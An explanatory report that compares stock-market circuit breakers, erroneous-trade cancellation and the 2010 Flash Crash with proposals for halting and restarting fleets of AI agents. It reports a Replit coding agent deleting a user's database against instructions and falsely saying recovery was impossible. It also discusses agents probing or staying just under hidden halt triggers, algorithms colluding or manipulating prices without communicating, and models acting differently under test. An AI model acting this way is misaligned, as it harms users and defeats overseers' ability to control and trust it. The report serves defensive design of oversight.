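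In 1994, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this argument using a two-period model. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a fuller model, in which investors trade continuously and know the rule. Adding a breaker to this market made prices much more volatile near the trigger and caused trading to surge, which made a halt more likely. They also found some support for these predictions in market data. In their model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

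In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for the effect in China using minute-by-minute prices of CSI 300 futures, contracts whose value depends on the future level of the CSI 300 stock index. They found sudden price jumps in 13 of 2,700 minutes (0.48%) in the ten trading days before the breaker took effect, and in 10 of 624 minutes (1.60%) while it was in force. The jumps were also more than twice as large on average while the breaker was in force.

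Jian and colleagues also found that jumps became more likely as the index approached the trigger, even after they accounted for recent returns, volatility and trading conditions. This suggests that the extra jumps in January weren't simply the result of a worse month. In an earlier period, when the index made a similarly large move with no breaker in force, its distance from the 5% level wasn't significantly related to the chance of a jump. Ordinary volatility didn't rise near the trigger, and neither did the chance that the next price change would be a fall, so the evidence for a magnet effect depends on a handful of jumps over four days.

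The American evidence points the other way. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts, although the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices had fallen faster as they neared the trigger. The MWCB Working Group pointed out that on 11 March the index fell to 6.07% below its previous close without reaching the 7% trigger. On the four halt days, it kept falling after the halt and reached its low well away from either trigger.

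This last argument is mostly irrelevant, because the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt. Three of the four days also provide little evidence about the effect, since most of the fall had happened overnight and traders had only minutes to rush. The best test is 18 March, when the index fell for about two hours before it hit the trigger. Shortly before the halt, traders in most types of stock were still showing about as many shares at the best prices as in January, so they don't seem to have been panicking.

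*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) likewise found no rush before 3,271 brief trading interruptions in individual European stocks. But *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) still described the question as unsettled after nearly three decades of research.

The results from China and the United States may both be right. A 15-minute halt is a nuisance for most investors, but being unable to sell until the next day can be very expensive. The 20% level is the closest American equivalent of China's second trigger, and the index has never come near it since the present rule began. The working group declined to say whether that trigger would have a magnet effect.

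### Why linked markets have to stop together

If an exchange halts stocks while futures on the same stocks keep trading, anyone desperate to sell can sell futures instead. The futures price then falls, and traders who would normally buy the cheap futures and sell the stocks can't. When the stocks reopen, the low futures price may start another wave of selling.

In March 2020, S&P 500 futures couldn't trade more than 5% below the previous close overnight, while stocks didn't halt until they had fallen 7%. On 9, 12 and 16 March, the futures reached their limit before the stock market opened and stopped there. Traders could see that stocks would open at least 5% down, but they couldn't tell from the futures price whether to expect a fall of 6% or 12%.

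The halts also reached CME's futures exchange late because CME didn't receive the data feed that carried the halt message to the stock exchanges. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in those minutes, and CME let the trades stand. Options exchanges received the message automatically but still had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun.

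In October 2020 CME changed its overnight limit to 7%. It also began reopening futures five minutes before stocks after a 15-minute halt, so that stock traders have a current futures price.

### Proposals for AI agents

Proposals to halt large populations of AI agents are much less specific than the stock market's rule. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a market in which specialised agents buy services from one another. Monitored gateways would separate it from the open internet. They worry that such agents could together acquire dangerous abilities that none has alone.

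Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that would work in tiers. If agents in one part of the market suddenly traded much faster, the system could charge them more per transaction or limit their requests. The last tier would pause all non-essential activity. Possible warning signs include a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of a resource, and agents creating new tools unusually quickly. The proposal doesn't give numbers for any of these.

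A pause would end only when the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained. That is sensible if the danger is an unknown fault, but it gives up one of the better features of the stock market's halt, its known end time. An agent with a deadline has more reason to rush if the pause could last all day.

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute suggest similar tiers for resources that agents share, with a pause if the agents' total use passes a limit. A platform that hosts all the agents can measure that total. Nobody can measure it on the open internet, so the researchers suggest that organisations pool their observations, though the methods for doing so are at an early stage.

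In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) discussed the risk that trading agents respond alike to the same event and make a bad day in the markets worse. She asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She posed this as a question for the Bank's research, which includes simulations of trading agents, and didn't propose a rule. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, nevertheless saw the speech as a possible move away from the Bank's long-held view that existing rules were enough.

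A circuit breaker based on prices halts trading whether people or AI models cause the crash. In a market that already has one, a separate breaker for AI would have to do something more, such as act before prices had fallen far or stop only the orders from a faulty model. To stop only those orders, exchanges would need to know which model was behind each order. Europe's algorithm identifiers come close to this, but a firm can keep the same identifier when the provider changes the model.

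### Finding an index for a fleet

The S&P 500 is a good trigger because it covers 500 companies, is calculated from trades anyone can check, is hard for one trader to move, and rarely gives a false alarm. From 1962 to early 2021, it fell 7% below the previous close on only 16 days. The working group considered using the index fund SPY instead, but a single product can jump for no good reason. In December 2020, a burst of orders sent SPY from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in under a second.

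An index can also be out of date, as the published S&P 500 was just after the opening on 24 August 2015. SPY, a fund that tracks the index, had fallen by more than 7%, but the market didn't halt. S&P has since changed its method to use trades from all exchanges. The working group also found that nobody outside S&P calculated a backup, so it called the index a single point of failure.

No single number describes the condition of an agent fleet as well as a stock index describes a market. One possible substitute is the number of agents that their own monitors have paused. If about 20 of a company's 10,000 agents are normally paused at any time, and then 200 are paused within ten minutes, something those agents share has probably gone wrong.

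Experience in markets suggests that a count of paused agents would miss some emergencies. No more than three S&P 500 stocks were paused before any of the four market-wide halts in March 2020. In a fleet, the count would miss a fault that made every agent overspend by too little to trigger its own monitor. The operator would need a second measure, such as the fleet's total spending compared with the work it had completed.

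Each additional measure adds false alarms. If a system checks 20 measures every minute, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering wrongly, it will halt the fleet by mistake about ten times a year. Requiring two unrelated measures to trigger together would eliminate nearly all of these mistaken halts, but would also delay some necessary ones.

### Who could stop everyone

A company can halt its own fleet, and a marketplace can halt the agents that trade on it. When agents belong to thousands of operators, the company that provides their model is probably best placed to halt them. It can refuse requests to one version of a model within seconds. If that version is the source of the fault, agents running on other models can continue.

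This wouldn't stop agents that run on downloaded copies of open models. Some operators also set up their agents to switch to another provider when the first is unavailable. If the fault lies in the task or in a poisoned website rather than in the model, those agents will keep doing harm on a different model, much as desperate sellers would move to futures if the stock market closed but the futures market stayed open.

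Providers would therefore have to act together, but Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has convened operators to arrange this. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it ordered a halt that turned out to be unnecessary. Tomašev and colleagues add that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of any central power to stop agents.

The stock market's conference call would be easy to copy. On each of the four days in March 2020 when trading halted across the market, the New York Stock Exchange opened a call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses before the index had fallen 7%, and kept it open until every stock was trading again. Model providers, cloud companies and payment networks could set up a similar call before they agreed on any automatic trigger.

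### Would agents see a halt coming?

Agents could respond to a published trigger in two ways. An agent that has to buy 500 laptops by Friday might place all its orders at once if it can tell that a pause is likely, which is the magnet effect. Agents that run on the same model may reach that conclusion within the same few seconds. Or a group of agents that benefits from heavy activity could keep it just below the trigger and never be stopped. Tomašev and colleagues expect the second problem, so they want triggers that change and are hidden from participants. Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping triggers secret.

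Keeping the limit secret should make it harder to stay just below it, but may do little to stop agents from rushing to act before a halt. If agents know that a limit exists and see unusually high activity, the cautious ones may rush even earlier than they would if they knew the number. An operator can also find a secret limit by testing it repeatedly. If a rate limit lies between 1,000 and 2,000 requests a minute, an operator that always tries the middle of the remaining range can find it exactly in about ten attempts. That is easy with a limit on one agent, but hardly anyone could test a system-wide halt ten times without being noticed.

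Stock exchanges publish their full rule for halting the market, and the working group cited the rule's simplicity and certainty as reasons to keep it. Some members said that differences in how exchanges handled orders caused confusion after the first halt in March 2020, but that experience had reduced the confusion by the later halts. A reasonable compromise for agents would be to hide the exact trigger but publish what happens in a pause, including how long it normally lasts and whether agents keep their places in queues. Agents have less reason to rush if they lose little by waiting.

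The choice of what triggers a halt may help too. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that a halt triggered by volatility causes less of a magnet effect than one triggered by a price level. Whether this holds for agents is unknown, but the result is a reason to test triggers based on how erratically a fleet behaves as well as how much it does.

### The cost of stopping essential services

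Most people can manage without trading stocks for 15 minutes, but a market-wide pause of AI agents could stop the ones that order a hospital's medicines, answer calls about gas leaks or pay wages. That is presumably why Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity. They don't say what counts as essential or who would decide, and every operator would have a reason to claim that its own agents qualify.

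Even a good list could fail because agents depend on one another. Suppose the hospital's ordering agent is exempt, but the supplier's sales agent is not. The hospital can send orders during the pause, but nobody will process them. Exempting the supplier's agent as well may not be enough, because it might use a third company's agent to arrange delivery.

A fallback that doesn't use agents avoids this problem. The hospital could keep two days' supply of important medicines, and the supplier could have staff who can take orders by telephone. Breeden raised similar questions about banks hit by a cyberattack or a faulty software update, like the one from the security company CrowdStrike that caused widespread disruption in 2024. She asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian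 programme launched in 2022.

Fallbacks cost money and tend to become unreliable when nobody uses them. Staff who haven't taken an order by telephone for three years may not know where to enter it. The American exchanges' data processors test the market-wide halt four times a year, and the working group recommended that the most important trading firms take part in at least one test. A hospital and its suppliers could run a similar test by switching off the ordering agents for an hour on a quiet day and checking whether the medicines still arrive.

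## Cancelling bad trades and starting again

A halt stops further trading but leaves earlier trades in place, including any at absurd prices. Exchanges can cancel the worst of these as "clearly erroneous". They also have to restart trading without causing new errors.

### Who can cancel a trade

Suppose a stock last traded at $20.00, and after the regular session a broker sells 1,000 shares at $15.50 because somebody typed the wrong price. The broker can ask the exchange to cancel the trade, giving the details and explaining why it believes the trade was a mistake. *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2021), the request form used by MIAX, a smaller exchange, allows 30 minutes from the time of the trade. Under exchange rules filed with the SEC, the exchange then notifies the other party, generally within 30 minutes, and can ask both for evidence.

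An officer of the exchange decides, mainly by comparing the price with a reference price, which is usually the last trade on any market before the disputed one. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, which covers trades made away from exchanges, sets these thresholds:

| Reference price or event | Regular session | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
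| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities affected within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more affected within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The sale at $15.50 was 22.5% below the reference price, so the officer would normally cancel it. A sale at $16.10 would be 19.5% below the reference price and would normally stand, despite costing the seller $3,900. If fewer than five securities are involved, the officer may also consider other factors, such as news about the company.

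Officers can also act without a request, generally within 30 minutes of learning about a trade and at the latest before trading starts the next day. On MIAX, the losing side has 30 minutes to appeal. Under FINRA's retired rule, *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions*, a committee heard appeals, and the cancellation stayed in force in the meantime. Nobody can appeal a ruling that FINRA makes jointly with an exchange, which avoids the risk that separate appeals leave identical trades cancelled on one market and valid on another.

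These thresholds now matter much less during the regular session. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) let price bands replace the review of trades in those hours, with limited exceptions. Under FINRA's version, an officer can still intervene if the bands were missing, if a technical fault let a trade through, or in some cases if the reference price was wrong.

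### A threshold chosen after the crash

On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, one stock opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*). As the markets closed, exchange officials agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. Moise and Flaherty put the total at over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. That was about 0.1% of the 17 million trades in listed stocks between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m.

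Someone who had sold a $40 share for $16.00 got it back, but someone who had sold one for $16.50 did not. The bigger problem was that nobody could have known the cutoff during the crash. For an event involving five or more securities, the rules let exchanges cancel trades at least 10% away from the reference price or choose any higher threshold.

Consider a trader who bought 10,000 shares at $20 while a $40 stock was collapsing, and sold them at $30 a few minutes later. Her result depended on a number that the exchanges hadn't yet chosen:

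| Threshold | Purchase at $20 | Sale at $30 | Result once the stock is back at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cancelled | Cancelled | Nothing |
| 30% | Cancelled | Stands | Loss of $100,000 |
| 60% | Stands | Stands | Profit of $100,000 |

With a 30% threshold, she has sold shares she no longer owns and must buy them at $40 to deliver them. A cautious trader might therefore stay out of a collapsing market that badly needs buyers like her, even if she was sure the price would recover. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) concluded that unclear cancellation rules had added to the uncertainty that makes fast traders withdraw. It also blamed late price data but didn't estimate how much each had contributed.

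In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds of 10% for events involving five to 19 securities and 30% for larger ones. In a large event, the trader would now know that a purchase above $28 was safe from cancellation, provided the exchanges used $40 as the reference price. The exchanges kept some freedom to choose a different reference price. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) summarises comments from several people who objected to this.

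Traders can also game fixed thresholds. One commenter warned that a trader could deliberately cause an erroneous trade in one more security to push an event into the 30% category. For example, a trader who had bought all 19 fallen stocks at a 20% discount could keep his purchases by causing a bad trade in a twentieth.

Four commenters wanted exchanges to adjust the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it. If an exchange had changed the trader's purchase price from $20 to $28, her purchase would still have covered the shares she sold, and she would have made $20,000. Price adjustment looks like the better remedy when people have already acted on a trade, but the SEC approved the cancellation rules without waiting for it.

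### How a reopening auction works

An exchange restarts trading after a pause with an auction, because otherwise the first few orders to arrive could set a very odd price. During the pause, it collects orders without matching them. It publishes an indicative price, the price at which the orders so far would trade, and updates it as traders add, change and cancel orders. If the indicative price is $18, a trader who thinks the stock is worth $20 has a good reason to add a bid, which tends to push the price up. When the pause ends, the exchange chooses the price at which the most shares can trade, and everyone who trades gets that price.

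Suppose buyers have ordered 400 shares at any price, 500 at up to $20.10, 600 at up to $20.00 and 800 at up to $19.90. Sellers have offered 300 at any price, 400 at $19.90 or more, 700 at $20.00 or more and 500 at $20.10 or more.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19.90 | 2,300 | 700 | 700 |
| $20.00 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| $20.10 | 900 | 1,900 | 900 |

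The auction price is $20.00, and bids for 100 shares at that price go unfilled. The sellers who offered 300 shares at any price also get $20.00. In ordinary trading just after a crash, they might have sold to a single bidder at $12.

### The morning NYSE skipped its auctions

The New York Stock Exchange opens each of its stocks with a similar auction. On 24 January 2023 it started trading in 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities without one. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) traces the failure to the evening before, when staff switched on the backup trading system for maintenance. They meant to shut it down afterwards, but sent the commands to the primary system, which was already off. At about 11 p.m. an automatic check of the backup failed. Staff knew it had failed partly because the maintenance wasn't finished, so they marked the check as resolved. They didn't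 notice that it had also failed because the backup was still running.

During the night the backup sent out meaningless quotes, with a price and quantity of zero, for the 2,824 securities. At 1:48 a.m. staff noticed that both systems were on, so they shut down the backup and restarted the primary. The restart cleared the primary's memory, but when the primary reconnected to its market data feed, the feed again showed that these securities had already had a quote that day. The software was programmed to treat a quote as proof that the opening auction was over.

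At 9:30 the system therefore went straight to ordinary trading. It cancelled the auction-only orders and matched the rest. In 84 securities, the first trades were so far from prices elsewhere that the price bands formed in the wrong place and trading paused almost immediately. One company's share price swung by more than 27% within milliseconds. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all systems were operational, but its staff didn't discover the missing auctions until about 10:09.

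The exchange then cancelled 4,341 trades in 251 securities, according to its statement in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023). These trades had taken place before the bands arrived, at prices the bands' percentages would have ruled out. Because those percentages were already public, the exchanges didn't have to negotiate a threshold as they had in 2010. Still, some cancellations went through only the next day, and the exchange paid its members more than $5.77 million for trading losses. In March 2026 the SEC fined it $9 million.

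The exchange had monitored whether each stock was open, but not whether its auction had happened. It now checks both. A second person must approve any decision to override a failed check, and the primary system keeps its own record of completed auctions.

### What an operator can undo

Exchanges can cancel entries in their shared records because both brokers accepted the cancellation rules in advance. Trades usually settle on the next business day, when the shares and money change hands. FINRA can cancel several days of trades in a security if they were all based on the same badly wrong information about how it was issued, but it can't cancel trades that have reached their settlement date.

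AI agents' actions fall into three groups:

| Type | Example | What the operator can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing code under version control, which keeps every earlier version | Restore the earlier version | Whatever the new code did while it ran |
| Compensable | Buying 500 printers | Return or resell them | Shipping costs and lost time |
| Irreversible | Publishing a password | Change the password | Anything somebody copied first |

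An action's group depends partly on how the operator has set up the system. Deleting a file is irreversible on some systems but easy to reverse on one that keeps deleted files for 30 days. An operator can also create something like a settlement period by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the emails before they go out, and it would annoy customers who expect an immediate answer.

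In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an app. Lemkin said on social media that he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data, because the platform still had an earlier copy. Operators should keep such copies where agents can't delete them, and shouldn't rely on the agent that caused the damage to say whether it can be repaired.

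Purchases from outside companies are harder to undo because the seller may have no obligation to take anything back. A marketplace where agents trade could adopt membership rules that allow it to cancel certain sales, for instance those at least 30% away from the past hour's average price. It would need to publish the threshold in advance, since an agent that had already resold the goods would be in the same position as the trader who had sold her shares at $30. Adjusting the price would often do less damage than cancelling the sale.

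### Restarting a fleet in stages

Before restarting a fleet, the operator has to find any false information that remains after the stop. Suppose a faulty agent marked 300 unpaid invoices as paid in a shared task list. Clearing every agent's memory won't help if the restarted agents read the same list and skip those invoices. NYSE's primary system had a similar problem when it picked up the false quotes again from its data feed. The operator should compare the list with the bank's records before the restart.

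A reopening auction collects orders before matching them, and this is the step that applies best to fleets of agents. If forty agents were each about to order the same replacement part when they stopped, the operator can gather their pending requests, see the duplication and release only one. The auction's other step, finding a single price, is useful only when agents compete for something scarce, such as computing time.

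The operator can then restart a few agents and wait before adding more. Suppose 10 agents out of 1,000 complete 20 tasks each in the first half hour. If the fault is still there and affects one task in a hundred, the chance that it shows up at least once in those 200 tasks is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A second stage with 100 agents would almost certainly reveal the fault. But if the fault affects only one task in 10,000, the chance of detecting it is about 2% in the first stage and 18% in the second. Staged restart is therefore good at catching common faults but poor at catching rare ones, so irreversible actions should stay under tight limits for longer. The first agents also need to do varied jobs, because ten agents that summarise documents will not reveal a fault in payments. Somebody also has to check the results, such as whether the payments reached the right suppliers, because relying on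 a dashboard that shows only that the agents are running would repeat NYSE's mistake.

Agents that supply information should generally restart before those that depend on it. An agent that counts warehouse inventory should restart before the agent that orders more, just as index futures now reopen before stocks after a market-wide halt.

Restart plans also need practice. In 2019, the main American exchanges were preparing to test how they would open the day after a 20% fall had closed the market when they discovered that their plans differed, according to the MWCB Working Group. They agreed to use their normal opening procedures, which they use every trading day. An operator could likewise start its fleet in stages after every routine update, so that staff know the procedure before an emergency.

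## Cascades, herding and collusion among agents that each follow the rules

A staged restart can reveal a fault present in each agent, but it reveals much less about problems that arise only when thousands of agents react to one another, because the first ten agents restarted can't reproduce them. The best-known market example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when most of the programs involved seem to have worked as their owners intended.

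### Selling 9% of the volume

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. A sale of that size usually took about five hours, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator put this program at the centre of their report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length.

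| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The futures price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than before |
| 2:45:28 | Bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the futures exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:51 | The program finishes |
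| 3:08 | The futures price is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

High-frequency traders and other buyers took the first contracts. Some of them bought futures and sold shares or the index fund SPY, which carried the selling into the stock market. High-frequency traders don't keep large positions, so they soon started selling too, largely to one another. The regulators' staff called this a "hot potato" effect, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

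The 9% rule made this worse. As *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains, the first sales raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, which raised the volume again. A simple model gives a sense of the danger. Suppose other traders would exchange B contracts a minute anyway, and high-frequency traders resell each of the program's contracts k times before somebody keeps it. If the program sold S contracts in the last minute, its sales in the next are

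0.09 × (B + (1 + k)S)

With B at 10,000 and no reselling, the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. They settle at about 1,960 with five resales and at 9,000 with nine. With eleven or more, the program sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts.

The exchange, CME, had an automatic safeguard against cascades of stop-loss orders. If those orders were about to move the price by more than 6 index points, the system paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the new price.

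The five-second pause was too short for most people to decide anything, but it interrupted the trading between programs and gave new bids time to arrive. Nobody can prove that the pause caused the price to recover. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 in under six minutes afterwards, while the price was rising. The return of buyers seems to have mattered more than the number of contracts for sale.

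The pause covered only futures. Some shares and funds kept falling after futures had turned, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

### Who caused the crash?

News reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which said it hadn't intended to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). CME defended the sale, pointing out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. But volume is a poor measure of how much the market can absorb when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the E-mini's high-frequency traders and market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, and the program had more than twelve times as many to sell.

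Some researchers doubt that the program pushed the price down directly. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately. But Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues review, found that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They also suggest that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and SPY may have broken down.

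Kirilenko and colleagues studied the high-frequency traders using records that identified every account in the E-mini. These traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three days before, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour. This is good evidence that the fast programs didn't malfunction, but they may still have contributed to the crash. Even on ordinary days, the high-frequency traders tended to sell as the price fell, whereas market makers tended to buy. This selling could do far more harm on an afternoon when bids were scarce. The official account drew on an early version of the study, so the two aren't independent.

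Nearly five years later, in April 2015, American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 counts, including fraud and manipulation. Just before the crash, he had placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel, according to Encyclopedia.pub. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. He may well have made the market more fragile, but nobody can measure how much he contributed, because his orders and the fund's were both in the market that afternoon and nobody can rerun it without one of them.

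If Sarao contributed to the 2010 crash, it was partly a case of manipulation, which surveillance of one trader could have caught. But catching him wouldn't have removed the feedback between the sell program and the traders who resold its contracts. An article on LSE's blog points to another such episode, a "flash rally" in US government bonds in October 2014.

### Measuring the whole population

Checking each firm separately would probably not have prevented the crash. The fund was hedging shares it owned, and its program fed the sale into the market gradually. The high-frequency traders' limits on their own positions did work, making each firm sell before it could lose much. But when many firms reach such limits in the same minute, they all have to sell, and stricter limits would have made them sell sooner.

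Somebody therefore has to measure the market as a whole. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) proposes a framework in which the risk depends on how varied the agents are, how closely their actions are linked, how much infrastructure they share and how much supervisors can see. Gong hasn't validated the full framework on data, but several of these factors are easy to measure.

Correlation is the most useful of them. If N agents each have activity that varies by σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ, their total varies by

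σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

In the earlier fleet of 1,000 agents, the total number of tool calls varied by only 0.7% because the agents were independent. If the correlation ρ between each pair of agents were just 0.05, which would be hard to notice in any one pair, the total would vary by about 5%. An operator can also estimate ρ from the variation in the total, without reading what any agent did. But agents may be busy at the same time because it is Monday morning, so the operator should compare each hour with the same hour in other weeks.

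A marketplace can measure concentration by squaring each model's share of the activity and adding the results. If one model handles 60% of the orders and two others handle 20% each, the sum is 0.44. Ten models with equal shares would give 0.10. The marketplace should repeat the calculation for everything else the agents share, such as price feeds, because ten different models may all read the same wrong price. A high sum means that a shared failure would be large, but it doesn't show whether one has begun.

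In 2010, the number of waiting bids was a much more urgent warning sign than trading volume. By the time of the pause, waiting bids had fallen below 1% of their level at the start of the day, but volume was very high, so anyone who watched only activity would have seen a busy market. The equivalent measure is the number of rooms still free for agents that book hotels, and the number of cases staff can still take for agents that refer difficult cases to people.

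The hot potato trading suggests another measure, the ratio of activity to results. Over 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings. A fleet operator could count the handoffs between agents per finished task. If a request to book a flight passes through six agents and returns to the first, the logs will show many handoffs but no booking.

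How long periods of market stress last matters as well as how often they happen. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained simulated traders with different goals. Those that followed the herd caused the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulators caused the fewest but most persistent ones. A monitor that only counted these periods would rank the manipulators as the safest traders.

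### Collusion without communication

A cascade is usually obvious once it starts, but collusion can go on indefinitely in a market that looks calm. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes simulations, run with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which learning algorithms colluded without exchanging messages.

Their algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of how much every possible action will earn in every situation. After acting, it updates the entry it used. Leaving out the value of future profits, the update is

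new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest profit

where α is the weight on new experience. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another to see what happens. It does this less and less as its estimates improve.

In a simulated market, these algorithms acted as speculators who receive news about an asset's value. The market also had a market maker, long-term investors who ignore the news, and noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A speculator with good news can buy heavily, but that raises the price and leaves less profit for the others. Members of a cartel would agree to buy less. The algorithms had made no such agreement, yet they learned to hold back and earned more than competing speculators would. This happened when there was little noise trading or a lot, but not in between.

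When there was little noise, the algorithms learned to punish heavy buying by all trading aggressively for a while once the price passed a threshold. They don't need to know which of them bought heavily, because the price shows that one did. Suppose each earns $8 a round by holding back, and one could earn $12 by buying heavily. If it then earns only $5 in each of the next four rounds, it has gained $4 and lost $12, so it learns to hold back. Noise makes collusion harder to sustain because it can push the price past the threshold when nobody has bought heavily, which probably explains why collusion disappears at moderate noise levels.

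When there was a lot of noise, the algorithms held back by mistake. Suppose heavy buying earns $10 on average and cautious buying $8, and an algorithm has estimated both correctly. Then one heavy purchase loses $30 by chance. If α is 0.1, the estimate for heavy buying falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = $6. The algorithm now prefers cautious buying, and if it has almost stopped experimenting, it may never find out that $6 is too low. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity", but it still reduces competition. In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices reflected less of the news.

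In a follow-up study, the algorithms had some ability to plan ahead. After good news, they collectively pushed the price above the asset's true value and then sold to traders who buy whatever has been rising. This manipulation, which they carried out without ever communicating, made prices more volatile.

Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets, because an algorithm can't detect whether it is in a laboratory. That is reasonable for an algorithm that relies on a table of estimates, but less so for agents built on language models. Breeden cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests. Real markets are also much more complicated than the simulation, and researchers can't check for the effect there because they don't know which traders use which algorithms.

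### Laws that look for an agreement

Regulators have traditionally wanted evidence of explicit communication or intent before treating traders' behaviour as collusion. Goldstein explains that this rests on the belief that people would struggle to keep up a cartel without talking about it. If investigators found no calls or messages, they could usually assume there was no cartel.

That assumption fails with learning algorithms. There are no messages to find, and the code may not be incriminating either. Michael Coscia's programmer could testify about the decoys Coscia had asked for, but a programmer who wrote a Q-learning algorithm would truthfully say that it was meant to make money. The collusion exists only in the table of estimates that the algorithm built afterwards.

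A law that looked at results instead, by forbidding profits above some level, could punish traders for being unusually good. A firm whose algorithm had become too cautious after one bad loss would also have trouble understanding what it had done wrong, and ordering it to trade more aggressively would be odd.

Testing the algorithm looks more promising. An investigator could run a copy in a simulated market, make one trader buy heavily and see whether the copy retaliates. Retaliation would be evidence of a punishment strategy, whatever the firm intended. The test wouldn't detect collusion that comes from excessive caution. The firm would also have to keep an exact copy of the algorithm from the time of the suspected trading.

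### Markets of language models

Language models learn habits from human writing, so a market of them may follow familiar patterns from the start. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, built some markets of 20 agents that all ran on one model and others of 24 agents split between two, using fourteen models altogether. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds.

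The agents had enough information to calculate that a share was worth 14 throughout, since it paid an average dividend of 0.7 a round and cash earned 5% (0.7 / 0.05 = 14). Bubbles still formed. The agents expected recent price changes to continue, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. During bubbles, some wrote that they were chasing momentum or riding the bubble.

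Prompts that discouraged these habits made bubbles significantly smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require the discouraging prompts as guardrails. These are easy to add, but an operator who expects to profit from a bubble has a reason to leave them out. The agents couldn't borrow, and they traded once a round in an auction, so the experiment is better evidence about herding than about crashes that take seconds.

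Agents can converge even without money at stake. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options and received no reward for agreeing.

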